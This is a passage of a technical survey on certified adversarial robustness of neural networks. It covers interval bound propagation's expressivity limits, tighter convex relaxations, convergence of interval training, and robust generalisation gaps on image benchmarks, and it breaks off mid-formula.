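The number of ReLUs in a single bump grows only linearly with the number of inputs m, but the construction needs too many bumps to be practical. For example, a function on the unit cube might change by no more than the largest change in any coordinate. With δ = 0.2, it may change by at most 0.1 per grid step, so the grid needs ten cells along every side. Choosing two of the eleven grid lines in each coordinate defines a hyperrectangle, which gives 55 choices per coordinate.

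| Inputs m | Grid cells, 10^m | Possible bumps per slice, 55^m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 55 |
| 2 | 100 | 3,025 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 166,375 |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 10^784 | about 10^1364 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 10^3072 | about 10^5346 |

Many of these bumps are redundant because they lie inside larger ones, and a slice needs only the bumps where f is high enough, but the growth is still exponential in m. For comparison, the large networks in the benchmark by Li and colleagues have about 200,000 neurons.

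These numbers describe one construction and are not a lower limit for every network. The function 2x₂, for positive x₂, needs only one ReLU for IBP to be exact, however many other inputs there are. Image classes might also have enough structure for a small network that interval analysis can verify. Baader and colleagues leave open how large the network must be and how hard it is to find by standard optimisation.

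### Other activations and the cost of construction

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem from ReLUs to "squashable" activation functions. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different limits on the left and right, as the sigmoid does, or if a small network of copies of it behaves this way. ReLU grows without limit, but it is squashable because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number turns it into an approximate step, and differences of steps give approximate indicator functions, which replace the bumps. Tanh, softplus and most other common activations are also squashable.

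Their construction also grows exponentially with the size of the domain, and Wang and colleagues asked whether a better one could avoid this. They considered the problem of estimating the range of a given network with outputs between 0 and 1. An error of at most 1/2 is trivial to achieve by answering 1/2 for both ends of the range. They showed that achieving any smaller error is strictly harder than NP-complete problems, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP.

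Computing a network's range is hard, so no method can quickly turn every network into one on which IBP is nearly exact. With such a method, converting a network and running IBP once would quickly give its range. Wang and colleagues conclude that constructing a provably robust network is hard even for someone who already has a robust one.

That conclusion concerns the worst case over all networks. Certified training looks for weights that fit one dataset and that IBP can verify, rather than converting an arbitrary network. The hardness result doesn't rule out finding such weights for photographs.

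### Floating-point networks

All these proofs assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, point out that the earlier constructions may need weights too large for a floating-point format, and that rounding breaks many steps of the proofs. For networks that compute in floating-point arithmetic, they proved a stronger theorem than the one for real numbers. For any target function, continuous or not, some network has IBP bounds exactly equal, with no slack δ, to the minimum and maximum of the rounded target on every box between −1 and 1.

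The theorem holds for ReLU, sigmoid and most other practical activations, and even for the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. With real numbers, a network with identity activations could only compute affine functions (a weighted sum plus a constant). Rounding makes floating-point addition and multiplication slightly nonlinear, and the construction uses these rounding errors. As a corollary, if a robust floating-point classifier exists, there is a network that makes exactly the same predictions and whose robustness IBP can prove. The interval analysis accounts for rounding, so the proof covers the network as the computer runs it.

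### What intervals cannot prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved two limits for networks over the real numbers. One uses a dataset of three points on a line, with negative labels at −2 and 2 and a positive label at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so boxes of any radius below 1 around them do not overlap. Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provable on this dataset if IBP proves the correct sign on the boxes of every radius below 1, and they prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape meets this definition.

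To see why, suppose that a network f did. Then f would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so f(−1) = 0 by continuity, and f(1) = 0 for the same reason. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two different points, IBP's output for some box strictly between those points includes that value. So there is a box [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 on which IBP cannot exclude 0. Some box around 0 with radius below 1 contains [a, b]. Since enlarging a box never shrinks IBP's output, IBP cannot exclude 0 on this larger box either, so it cannot prove that f is positive there.

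The underlying loss of information occurs at additions. Suppose that between two inputs, one neuron rises and another falls by the same amount, so their sum is unchanged. IBP records only the range of each neuron, so it also treats the midpoint of both ranges, which has the same sum, as possible. The proof works backwards through the earlier layers to show that a slightly smaller input box is enough to include this midpoint.

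The other limit applies to networks with a single hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require the network to output exactly −1 or +1 at each point. The network provably α-robustly classifies the points if IBP also proves that the output has the correct sign everywhere within a distance α of each point. For any α up to 1, no network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With α = 0.5, this rules out 9 or more points, even though a gap of length 1 separates the intervals around neighbouring points.

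A zigzag through nine points shows how loose IBP's bounds can be. The network starts at −1, adds ReLU(x − 2), and then adds a ReLU with alternating weights of −2 and +2 at each of the seven turning points from 4 to 16. Near the last point, x = 18, all eight ReLUs are active and their slopes sum to −1, so the network's true output on [17.5, 18.5] lies between −1.5 and −0.5. IBP instead adds the slopes' absolute values, which gives 1 + 7 × 2 = 15, and returns [−8.5, 6.5]. Spreading the slopes between ReLUs that open to the left and ReLUs that open to the right reduces this sum, but according to the theorem no arrangement reduces it enough for nine points.

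Ordinary robustness is achievable in both cases. Mirman and colleagues show that for any finite set of labelled points on a line, a network with one hidden layer can be robust at every radius for which the boxes do not overlap. The failure is in proving this robustness with interval analysis.

### Why the limits do not contradict the approximation theorem

A network with two hidden layers gets arbitrarily close to what the three-point result forbids. Let s(x; a, b) be a step that is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from b onwards:

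> s(x; a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − a)/(b − a)).

IBP is exact on such a step, because each neuron in it has only one input. Now pick a small number η and set

> f(x) = −1 + 2·s(x; −1 − η, −1 + η) − 2·s(x; 1 − η, 1 + η).

This network has four ReLUs. On the box from −1 + η to 1 − η, the left step is 1 and the right step is 0, so IBP returns exactly +1. On boxes of the same radius around −2 and 2, it returns exactly −1. IBP therefore verifies all three points at radius 1 − η. With η = 0.01, the verified radius is 0.99, and the largest possible is 1.

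For a slightly larger radius r around 0, IBP's lower bound is 2(1 − r)/η − 1, which is positive only for r below 1 − η/2. The true minimum is (1 − r)/η, which is positive for every r below 1. However small η is, the network is therefore robust at some radii where IBP can't prove it, as the impossibility result implies.

The two theorems therefore differ in whether the network may depend on the radius. For every radius below 1, there is a network that IBP can verify at that radius, but no single network works for all of these radii. As the radius approaches 1, the boxes around 0 and 2 approach x = 1, where a continuous function has to pass through 0, so the margin on the boxes shrinks towards 0. The approximation theorem needs a slack δ smaller than the margin, and no fixed positive δ stays below a margin that shrinks to 0. If the boxes stay a fixed distance apart, the margin has a positive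 minimum and the theorem applies.

Steps also remove the limit on alternating points. For α = 0.5, a network can place one step in each gap between neighbouring boxes. Each step is then exactly 0 or 1 on every box, so IBP returns exactly −1 or +1 for any number of points. The inner ReLU of a step creates a slope and the outer ReLU stops it, which a single hidden layer cannot do. Mirman and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with showing that two hidden layers are enough for interval approximation.

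Mirman and colleagues' theorems do not justify their claim to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. Researchers measure certified accuracy at a fixed radius, such as 8/255, on networks with several hidden layers. The three-point result matters at a fixed radius only if the boxes of different classes touch there, and then the data limits robustness, with or without IBP.

The floating-point theorem of Hwang and colleagues is also consistent with the proof for three points. That proof needs continuity, but a function on floating-point numbers can jump from negative to positive between two neighbouring numbers without passing through 0. Their theorem shows that a floating-point network can meet the requirement exactly after the points are rescaled to fit between −1 and 1.

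### Tighter relaxations

IBP is the loosest relaxation in common use, so we would expect tighter ones to do better. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which piecewise linear functions, the only kind a ReLU network can compute, have a network whose bounds are exact on every box. DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, bounds each ReLU between two lines. The triangle relaxation uses all three lines that enclose the graph of a ReLU and is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons jointly.

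| Relaxation | Monotone functions of one input | Convex functions of one input | All functions of one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

IBP can handle monotone functions because a network can build them from steps. All steps of a rising function are lowest at the left end of the box and highest at the right end, so adding their bounds gives the exact bounds of their sum. IBP fails on the convex function |x|. Because |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1, the result of Mirman and colleagues implies that IBP's output for some smaller box inside that range must include 1, although |x| stays below 1 there.

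Tighter relaxations are also exact on more of the networks that compute a given function. A simple network for a convex function with ten kinks uses one ReLU per kink, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives 1,024 possible networks. The triangle relaxation is exact on all of them, whereas DeepPoly with its lower line fixed at 0 is exact on only one. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that this wider choice of networks could lead to better ones if training with tight relaxations becomes easier.

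With two inputs, no single-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds on every box, even for the maximum of x and y. The natural network for this function is y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation's upper bound on the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at the corner (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. No other finite ReLU network gives exact bounds on all boxes either. Close enough to a suitable point on the diagonal x = y, every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. The network there reduces to the natural one without loosening the bounds, so its own bounds are also inexact on a small box around that point. Baader, Müller and colleagues find this surprising, because the maximum never decreases as x or y increases, so two corners of a box are enough to find its exact range.

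The failure concerns only exactness. The approximation theorem holds for any relaxation at least as tight as IBP, so for every δ some network computes the maximum to within δ and has bounds that are also accurate to within δ. A certificate requires only the correct sign of a margin, so a small enough δ suffices.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, showed that multi-neuron relaxations cannot always give exact bounds either. Their example has one input t between −1 and 1 and a hidden layer that computes u₁ = t + 1 and u₂ = ReLU(t). As t grows, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The remaining layers compute 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − ½|, which is at least 1 everywhere on this bent path. Any convex set that contains the path also contains the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), which passes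 through (1, ½), where the output is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore cannot give a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output makes the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't remove the barrier. Extra layers that pass their values on unchanged can separate the two halves of the network until no jointly relaxed group of layers spans both. Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% is inexact for some network. Only relaxing the entire network jointly is always exact.

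They also prove that, for any network and any one input region, an equivalent network exists on which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, so these must be known in advance. Clipping can make even IBP exact on a single region. On the unit square, the maximum of x and y equals 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)), and IBP returns exactly [0, 1]. On the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, it still returns [0, 1], although the true range is [0, 0.5]. The existence of an equivalent network for each region therefore does not by itself distinguish multi-neuron relaxations from simpler ones.

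A multi-neuron relaxation can bound the maximum of two numbers exactly. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes this maximum, and on the unit square the relaxation can keep the joint constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. The same network has exact bounds on every box, because its output is a linear function of a single layer, and a linear function has the same extremes on a set as on the set's convex hull. Mao and colleagues extend the exact bounds on the unit cube to any number of inputs by nesting maxima of two numbers. They suggest that certified training with multi-neuron relaxations may work better than current methods, which use single-neuron relaxations, but they leave practical algorithms to future work.

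## Does interval training find such networks, and what do they look like?

Training with interval bounds does find networks on which IBP is nearly exact, but these networks lose much of their benign accuracy. The second step of the survey's argument is that such training converges, but the theorem behind it does not explain this outcome. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, and on a dataset the size of MNIST it requires a perturbation radius of around 10⁻¹⁶ or less, while experiments on MNIST use 0.1 or 0.3. The evidence about real training therefore comes from experiments and from theory about simpler, linear networks.

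### The convergence theorem

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that IBP training can reach zero certified error on the training set. At that point IBP proves, for every training input, that the prediction is correct throughout its box. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLUs and separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of

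> f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ a_r · ReLU(w_r·x), summed over the m neurons.

The weight vectors w_r start as draws from a standard normal distribution. The output weights a_r are chosen at random from +1 and −1 and stay fixed during training. The loss on an input with margin u is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−u)). Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

For an input x, the value w_r·x stays within ε‖w_r‖₁ of its centre, where ‖w_r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A neuron with a_r = y supports the correct class, so IBP uses the lower end of its range. A neuron with a_r = −y opposes the correct class, so IBP uses the upper end:

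> IBP margin = (1/√m) · [ Σ supporting ReLU(w_r·x − ε‖w_r‖₁) − Σ opposing ReLU(w_r·x + ε‖w_r‖₁) ]

The paper prints a plus sign between the two sums, but its later derivatives use the minus.

The theorem also assumes that all input values lie between ε and 1, and that no two training boxes contain parallel inputs, meaning inputs that are multiples of each other. The network has no bias terms, so doubling the brightness of an image doubles f(x) and cannot change its sign. Two parallel images with different labels would therefore make zero error impossible. Under these assumptions, if ε is small enough and m is large enough, training reaches zero certified error on the training set with probability at least 1 − δ, but the theorem does not cover unseen inputs.

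### Why the proof needs a small radius

An update that raises the margin of one training input also changes the margins of the others. The Gram matrix H records these effects. Its entry H_ij is the inner product of the gradients of margins i and j with respect to the trained weights. Under gradient flow,

> rate of change of margin i = Σ_j p_j · H_ij, with p_j = 1/(1 + exp(margin j)).

Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of H stays at or above some positive number λ₀/2. The total loss then falls at a rate of at least (λ₀/2) · Σ p_j². Any input without a certificate has a margin of at most 0, so its p_j is at least 1/2, and the loss falls at a rate of at least λ₀/8 while any such input remains. Since the loss cannot fall below 0, every input must have a certificate by time 8 · (starting loss)/λ₀. Wang, Shi and colleagues claim that the loss falls exponentially, but their derivation replaces p_j²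 with the larger p_j, so it does not establish that rate. The argument above is still enough to show zero training error.

The next step is to show that the eigenvalues of H stay positive during training. At random initialisation, the expected H has a least eigenvalue λ₀, which is positive because of the assumption about parallel inputs. H changes during training mainly when neurons switch between active and inactive in the IBP formula. If no weight vector moves farther than a distance R, only neurons that started very close to their threshold can switch, and their expected share is proportional to R. With R of order δλ₀/(d^1.5 · n²), where d is the number of input values and n the number of training inputs, too few neurons switch to bring the least eigenvalue of H below λ₀/2.

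The factor 1/√m makes each weight vector move more slowly in a wider network, so training has longer before any of them has moved by R, and this time grows with √m. In ordinary training the starting loss does not grow with m, so a wide enough network always finishes within that time. In IBP training the starting loss does grow with m, because each active neuron's interval lowers the starting margin by ε‖w_r‖₁/√m and these reductions add up over the neurons instead of cancelling. The bound on the starting loss therefore contains a term of order n · √m · d · ε/δ. The time needed then also grows with √m, so extra width helps only if ε is below a threshold.

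The theorem gives this threshold as

> ε ≤ constant × δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 · n³).

The inequality in the proof leads to n⁴ instead of n³, which makes the threshold smaller still. A least eigenvalue cannot exceed the average of the diagonal entries, so λ₀ is at most about d, and δ is at most 1. Inserting these generous values for MNIST images, with d = 784, and leaving out the unstated constant gives:

| Training images n | Threshold as stated (n³) | Threshold from the proof (n⁴) |
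|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 60,000 (all of MNIST) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

A radius of 10⁻¹⁶ is about the rounding error of a double-precision number near 1. The theorem also has a second condition on ε, which comes from the argument about switching neurons, but at around 10⁻¹² for all of MNIST it is weaker. The width is just as far from practice. For ε = 0, Wang, Shi and colleagues require m to be of order n⁸d³/(λ₀⁴δ⁴), which with the same generous values is about 2 × 10³⁵ neurons. The required width increases with ε and becomes infinite at the threshold. (The theorem's formula for the width has a plus sign where the proof has the minus that produces this behaviour.)

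The proof does not cover radii above the threshold, but training may still succeed there. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained their kind of network to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart. At ε = 0.04 the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, and at larger radii it ended near the 50% expected from random guessing. They see this as consistent with the theorem. But they kept ε fixed throughout training, whereas practical methods raise it gradually from zero. Deeper networks trained this way have certificates for more than 90% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3. The failure at 0.04 is therefore evidence about their set-up more than about interval training in general.

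The theorem also concerns different networks from those in the approximation results. Mirman and colleagues showed that if a line has enough points with alternating labels, no network with one hidden layer can classify them all in a way that IBP can prove. The constructions that avoid this limit use at least two hidden layers. The survey's first two steps therefore do not show that training finds the networks that Baader and colleagues proved exist. Wang, Shi and colleagues left deeper networks, larger radii and a gradually increasing ε to future work. Depth is likely to make the proof's main difficulty worse, because the IBP loss at initialisation grows quickly with it. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that, on CIFAR-10, this loss is almost two orders of magnitude larger for a seven-layer convolutional network than for a five-layer one, and several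 orders larger again for an 18-layer residual network.

### Why loose intervals often train better

Training with a tighter relaxation usually gives worse results, even though a tighter relaxation certifies more inputs on a given network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

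| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on one ordinarily trained MNIST network. hBox uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs and treats everything else exactly. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN-IBP (R) computes intermediate bounds with IBP and the final bounds with CROWN. It differs from the training method called CROWN-IBP, which gradually replaces the loss based on these bounds with the plain IBP loss. On a fully connected network for FashionMNIST,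 a dataset of clothing images, CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% certified accuracy and IBP 40.4%, so IBP was not best in every experiment.

hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP, so limited expressiveness cannot explain these results. The problem must be in how gradient descent searches for weights, and Jovanović and colleagues trace it to two properties of the loss.

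One is continuity. Take the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with a single trainable weight w and an input x between −1 and 1. For w between −1 and 1, the ReLU is unstable and the true minimum of the output is 1, which IBP finds. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either 0 or its input, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds. When w is at most 0, it uses 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w exceeds 0, it uses the input x + w, and the lower bound becomes w. A tiny increase in w can therefore make the bound drop from 1 to nearly 0, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. In a large network, every unstable ReLU can cause such jumps.

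The other property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights along a straight line and track the output bound. With IBP, the bound is piecewise linear in the size of the shift. With DeepZ and CROWN, the slope of each upper line is a ratio of neuron bounds, and these ratios are multiplied and added from layer to layer, so the output bound becomes a ratio of polynomials, with degree up to 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons per layer. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

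The table fits this account, but IBP is the only relaxation in it with both favourable properties, so any other peculiarity of IBP would explain the results equally well. A controlled experiment on MNIST gives better evidence. Jovanović and colleagues widened every IBP interval before each ReLU, in a continuous version and in versions with jumps. At the same widening parameter, the versions with jumps are all strictly tighter than the continuous one. With the parameter set to 2, the continuous version reached 73.4% certified accuracy. The version with the most closely spaced jumps reached 11.3%, about what a network gets by labelling every digit a 1. The version with the most widely spaced jumps reached 78.3%, so when there were few jumps, the benefit of tighter intervals outweighed the harm from the jumps.

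Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations. Keeping CROWN's lower line fixed removes the jumps caused by its choice of line but creates new ones where a ReLU becomes inactive. Removing those too makes the relaxation much looser. None of their modifications gave better training results than IBP.

### Smoothing the loss of tighter relaxations

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the loss and left the relaxation as it was. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

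> smoothed loss(θ) = E [ loss(θ + η) ], with η drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Averaging turns the jump in the one-neuron example into a slope that gradient descent can follow. Balauca and colleagues prove that if the original loss does not grow too quickly, the smoothed loss is infinitely differentiable and its local minima are less sharp. On one small network, smoothing with σ = 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum of the DeepPoly loss, but a value ten times larger made the loss almost flat.

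Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so the experiments used two estimates. PGPE needs no gradients. It evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite perturbations of the weights and moves the weights away from the directions in which the loss rises. RGS averages the ordinary gradient over a few perturbed copies of the network, in this case two. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but where the loss jumps, it may not recover the true gradient of the smoothed loss. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.1 for a small three-layer network. A complete verifier checked every network, so the results do not depend on how well each relaxation certifies.

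| Relaxation in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

IBP performs best with ordinary gradients, but DeepPoly performs best with either form of smoothing. This reversal supports the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, since smoothing changes the loss surface without tightening any relaxation. Balauca and colleagues add that other causes may contribute to the paradox.

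Smoothing also helped on larger networks at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network trained with DeepPoly and RGS reached 72.6% benign and 59.3% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 70.6% and 56.4% on the same architecture. At large radii the advantage disappeared. On the small network at 8/255, IBP with ordinary gradients reached 25.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, while DeepPoly with PGPE reached 22.2%. DeepPoly also requires too much computation to train the larger CNN7, on which MTL-IBP with ordinary gradients still gives better results than any of the smoothed networks.

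### What interval training does to the weights

IBP's bounds are loose on most networks, so a low IBP loss requires weights that make them tighter. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this change. It defines propagation tightness as the width of the smallest interval that contains an output's true range, divided by the width of IBP's interval. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and one near 0 means its intervals are far too wide.

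For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true widths depend on |W₂W₁| and IBP's widths on |W₂||W₁|, where the bars denote entrywise absolute values. IBP's widths can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is linear where both ReLUs are active, and its output there is 2x₂ because the x₁ terms cancel. The true interval has a width of 4ε, but IBP counts each input twice and returns a width of 8ε, so the tightness is 0.5. The equivalent network 2·ReLU(x₂) has a tightness of 1.

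For ReLU networks in general, Mao, Müller and colleagues calculate tightness on an infinitely small box, where no neuron changes state. On a small MNIST network, this value differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

IBP bounds are very loose for randomly initialised networks. With k hidden neurons, the random positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the true width grows only with √k, while the IBP width grows with k. The expected tightness of a linear network with one hidden layer is therefore about √(π/(2k)), or 0.056 for k = 500. Expected tightness shrinks exponentially with depth. Scaling all the weights doesn't change the tightness, because both widths change by the same factor.

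IBP training reverses this. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and under several conditions on the gradients, the extra loss from the intervals pushes the weights towards greater tightness. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the tightness of a small ReLU network rose to 0.98 as the training radius increased. Adversarial training hardly changed it.

In the convergence theorem, by contrast, the weights hardly move. With the same generous values for MNIST, the distance R is only around 10⁻¹². IBP's interval widths depend on the sizes of the weights, so the widths stay practically the same during this training, and the network gains its certificates by raising its margins above the uncertainty in the bounds. The theorem therefore describes a different process from the one that makes real networks verifiable.

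### The cost of tight bounds

Requiring exact interval bounds restricts what a network can compute. In a linear network with one hidden layer, IBP is exact on every box only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. If no weight is zero, then for any two inputs and two outputs, the signs of three of the four effects determine the sign of the fourth. Such a network cannot compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen independently.

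Zero weights can make IBP exact whatever the output weights are, provided each hidden neuron depends on only one input and no two depend on the same one. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that this requires a wide layer. They consider images that vary in only k independent directions, which a linear layer of k neurons can compress and reconstruct without loss. When the directions are random and the number of pixels is large, IBP enlarges the radius of a box about 64-fold on average for k = 100, and even the smallest box containing every possible output has a radius about 8 times the original. With as many neurons as pixels, the layer can copy every pixel, and the box keeps its size.

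The following results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 show how much accuracy interval training loses. COLT is a certified training method that uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The accuracies for both methods come from earlier publications.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Benign | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
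| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, benign accuracy falls as tightness rises. Benign accuracy is 18 points lower with IBP training than with adversarial training at 2/255, and 27 points lower at 8/255. Not all of this loss is due to tightness, since COLT at 8/255 is also far less accurate than adversarial training even though its bounds are still very loose.

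The effect of tighter bounds on certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, the network with the tightest bounds has the lowest certified accuracy, but at 8/255, the two networks with the tightest bounds have the highest. At a small radius, even loose bounds leave enough of the margin for a complete verifier to finish the proof. Certification at a large radius requires tight bounds, even if they greatly reduce benign accuracy.

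The restriction also affects how well networks fit their training data. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured IBP-certified accuracy on the training images. This accuracy peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though more layers should make fitting easier. Extra width kept helping, with diminishing returns, up to 16 times the width of CNN7. On the test set, doubling the width of CNN7 raised certified accuracy only slightly, from 55.85% to 56.18% for IBP and from 62.84% to 63.28% for SABR. Since the limit already appears on the training images, poor generalisation cannot be its only cause.

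### Training with less of the interval bound

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP keep the smooth loss that interval bounds give, but push the network less strongly towards tightness. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a true minimum of 0.4 at the input (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3, while IBP's lower bound is −0.2.

SABR, the method from *Certified Training* (2022), makes the box smaller and places it near the worst input that an attack finds. Here the attack lowers x₂ to 0.2. A small box of radius r that just reaches this value gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 2r. With r = 0.1 the bound is 0.2, which is still too low but much closer to the truth than −0.2. SABR becomes adversarial training when r = 0 and ordinary IBP training when r = ε.

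Mao, Müller and colleagues varied r for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. As they reduced r from the full radius, benign and certified accuracy both rose until r was about 0.4ε, where tightness fell below 0.5. Tightness depended mainly on the size of the small box and much less on ε. Full IBP training therefore made the bounds tighter than certification required, which lowered both accuracies.

In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), MTL-IBP leaves the box unchanged and combines the verified loss, with weight α, and the adversarial loss, with weight 1 − α. In the example, the logistic loss is 0.80 at IBP's margin of −0.2 and 0.51 at the attack's margin of 0.4, so the combined loss with α = 0.1 is 0.54. One term of the gradient still pushes towards tighter bounds, but only a tenth as strongly as in IBP training.

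*TAPS* (2023) instead splits the network in two. IBP bounds the output of the first layers, and an attack then searches the resulting box for the values that make the remaining layers perform worst. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack may underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. The attack also runs the later layers on concrete values, so they add no interval error. In the small example, splitting after the first linear layer doesn't help, because the box already contains the impossible combination x₁ + x₂ = 0.9 and x₁ − x₂ = 1.1, and an attack that finds it returns −0.2, the same as IBP. TAPS can help only when IBP would have added further error in the later layers.

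All three methods can produce networks whose IBP bounds are too loose to prove much. For example, SABR's tightness on the four-layer network at 2/255 is 0.182, so IBP's intervals are more than five times as wide as they need to be. The gains in certified accuracy at small radii therefore depend on using a stronger verifier after training.

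## How much worse does robustness carry over to unseen data?

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack can drop much more than benign accuracy between training and test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network, a large convolutional architecture, against a PGD attack. Under attack, the network classified almost all training images correctly but only 47% of test images, a drop of about 50 percentage points. Its benign test accuracy was about 87%. Benign training accuracy must have been close to 100%, so that drop was only about 13 points. On MNIST, the same kind of training gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with a small gap between training and test images.

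Plain adversarial training still gives similar results. In *Generalist++* (2025), a wide residual network trained this way has 87.3% benign accuracy, 49.0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and 46.1% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. Improved methods do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from 2018 to 2024, and the most robust has 93.6% benign accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The leaderboard behind this comparison records only test results, so it does not show the network's robust generalisation gap. But because robust accuracy on the training set cannot exceed 100%, the gap is at most 24.7 points, about half the gap of 2018.

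The measured gap between robust accuracy on training and test images depends on the attack used. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses ten steps of PGD. If accuracy under the attack overestimates true robust accuracy more on one set of images than on the other, the measured gap is wrong.

### A model in which robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may simply be too small for robust training. They support this with a model in which robust learning provably needs more examples than ordinary learning. There are two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an input has d coordinates:

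> x = y·θ + σ·z

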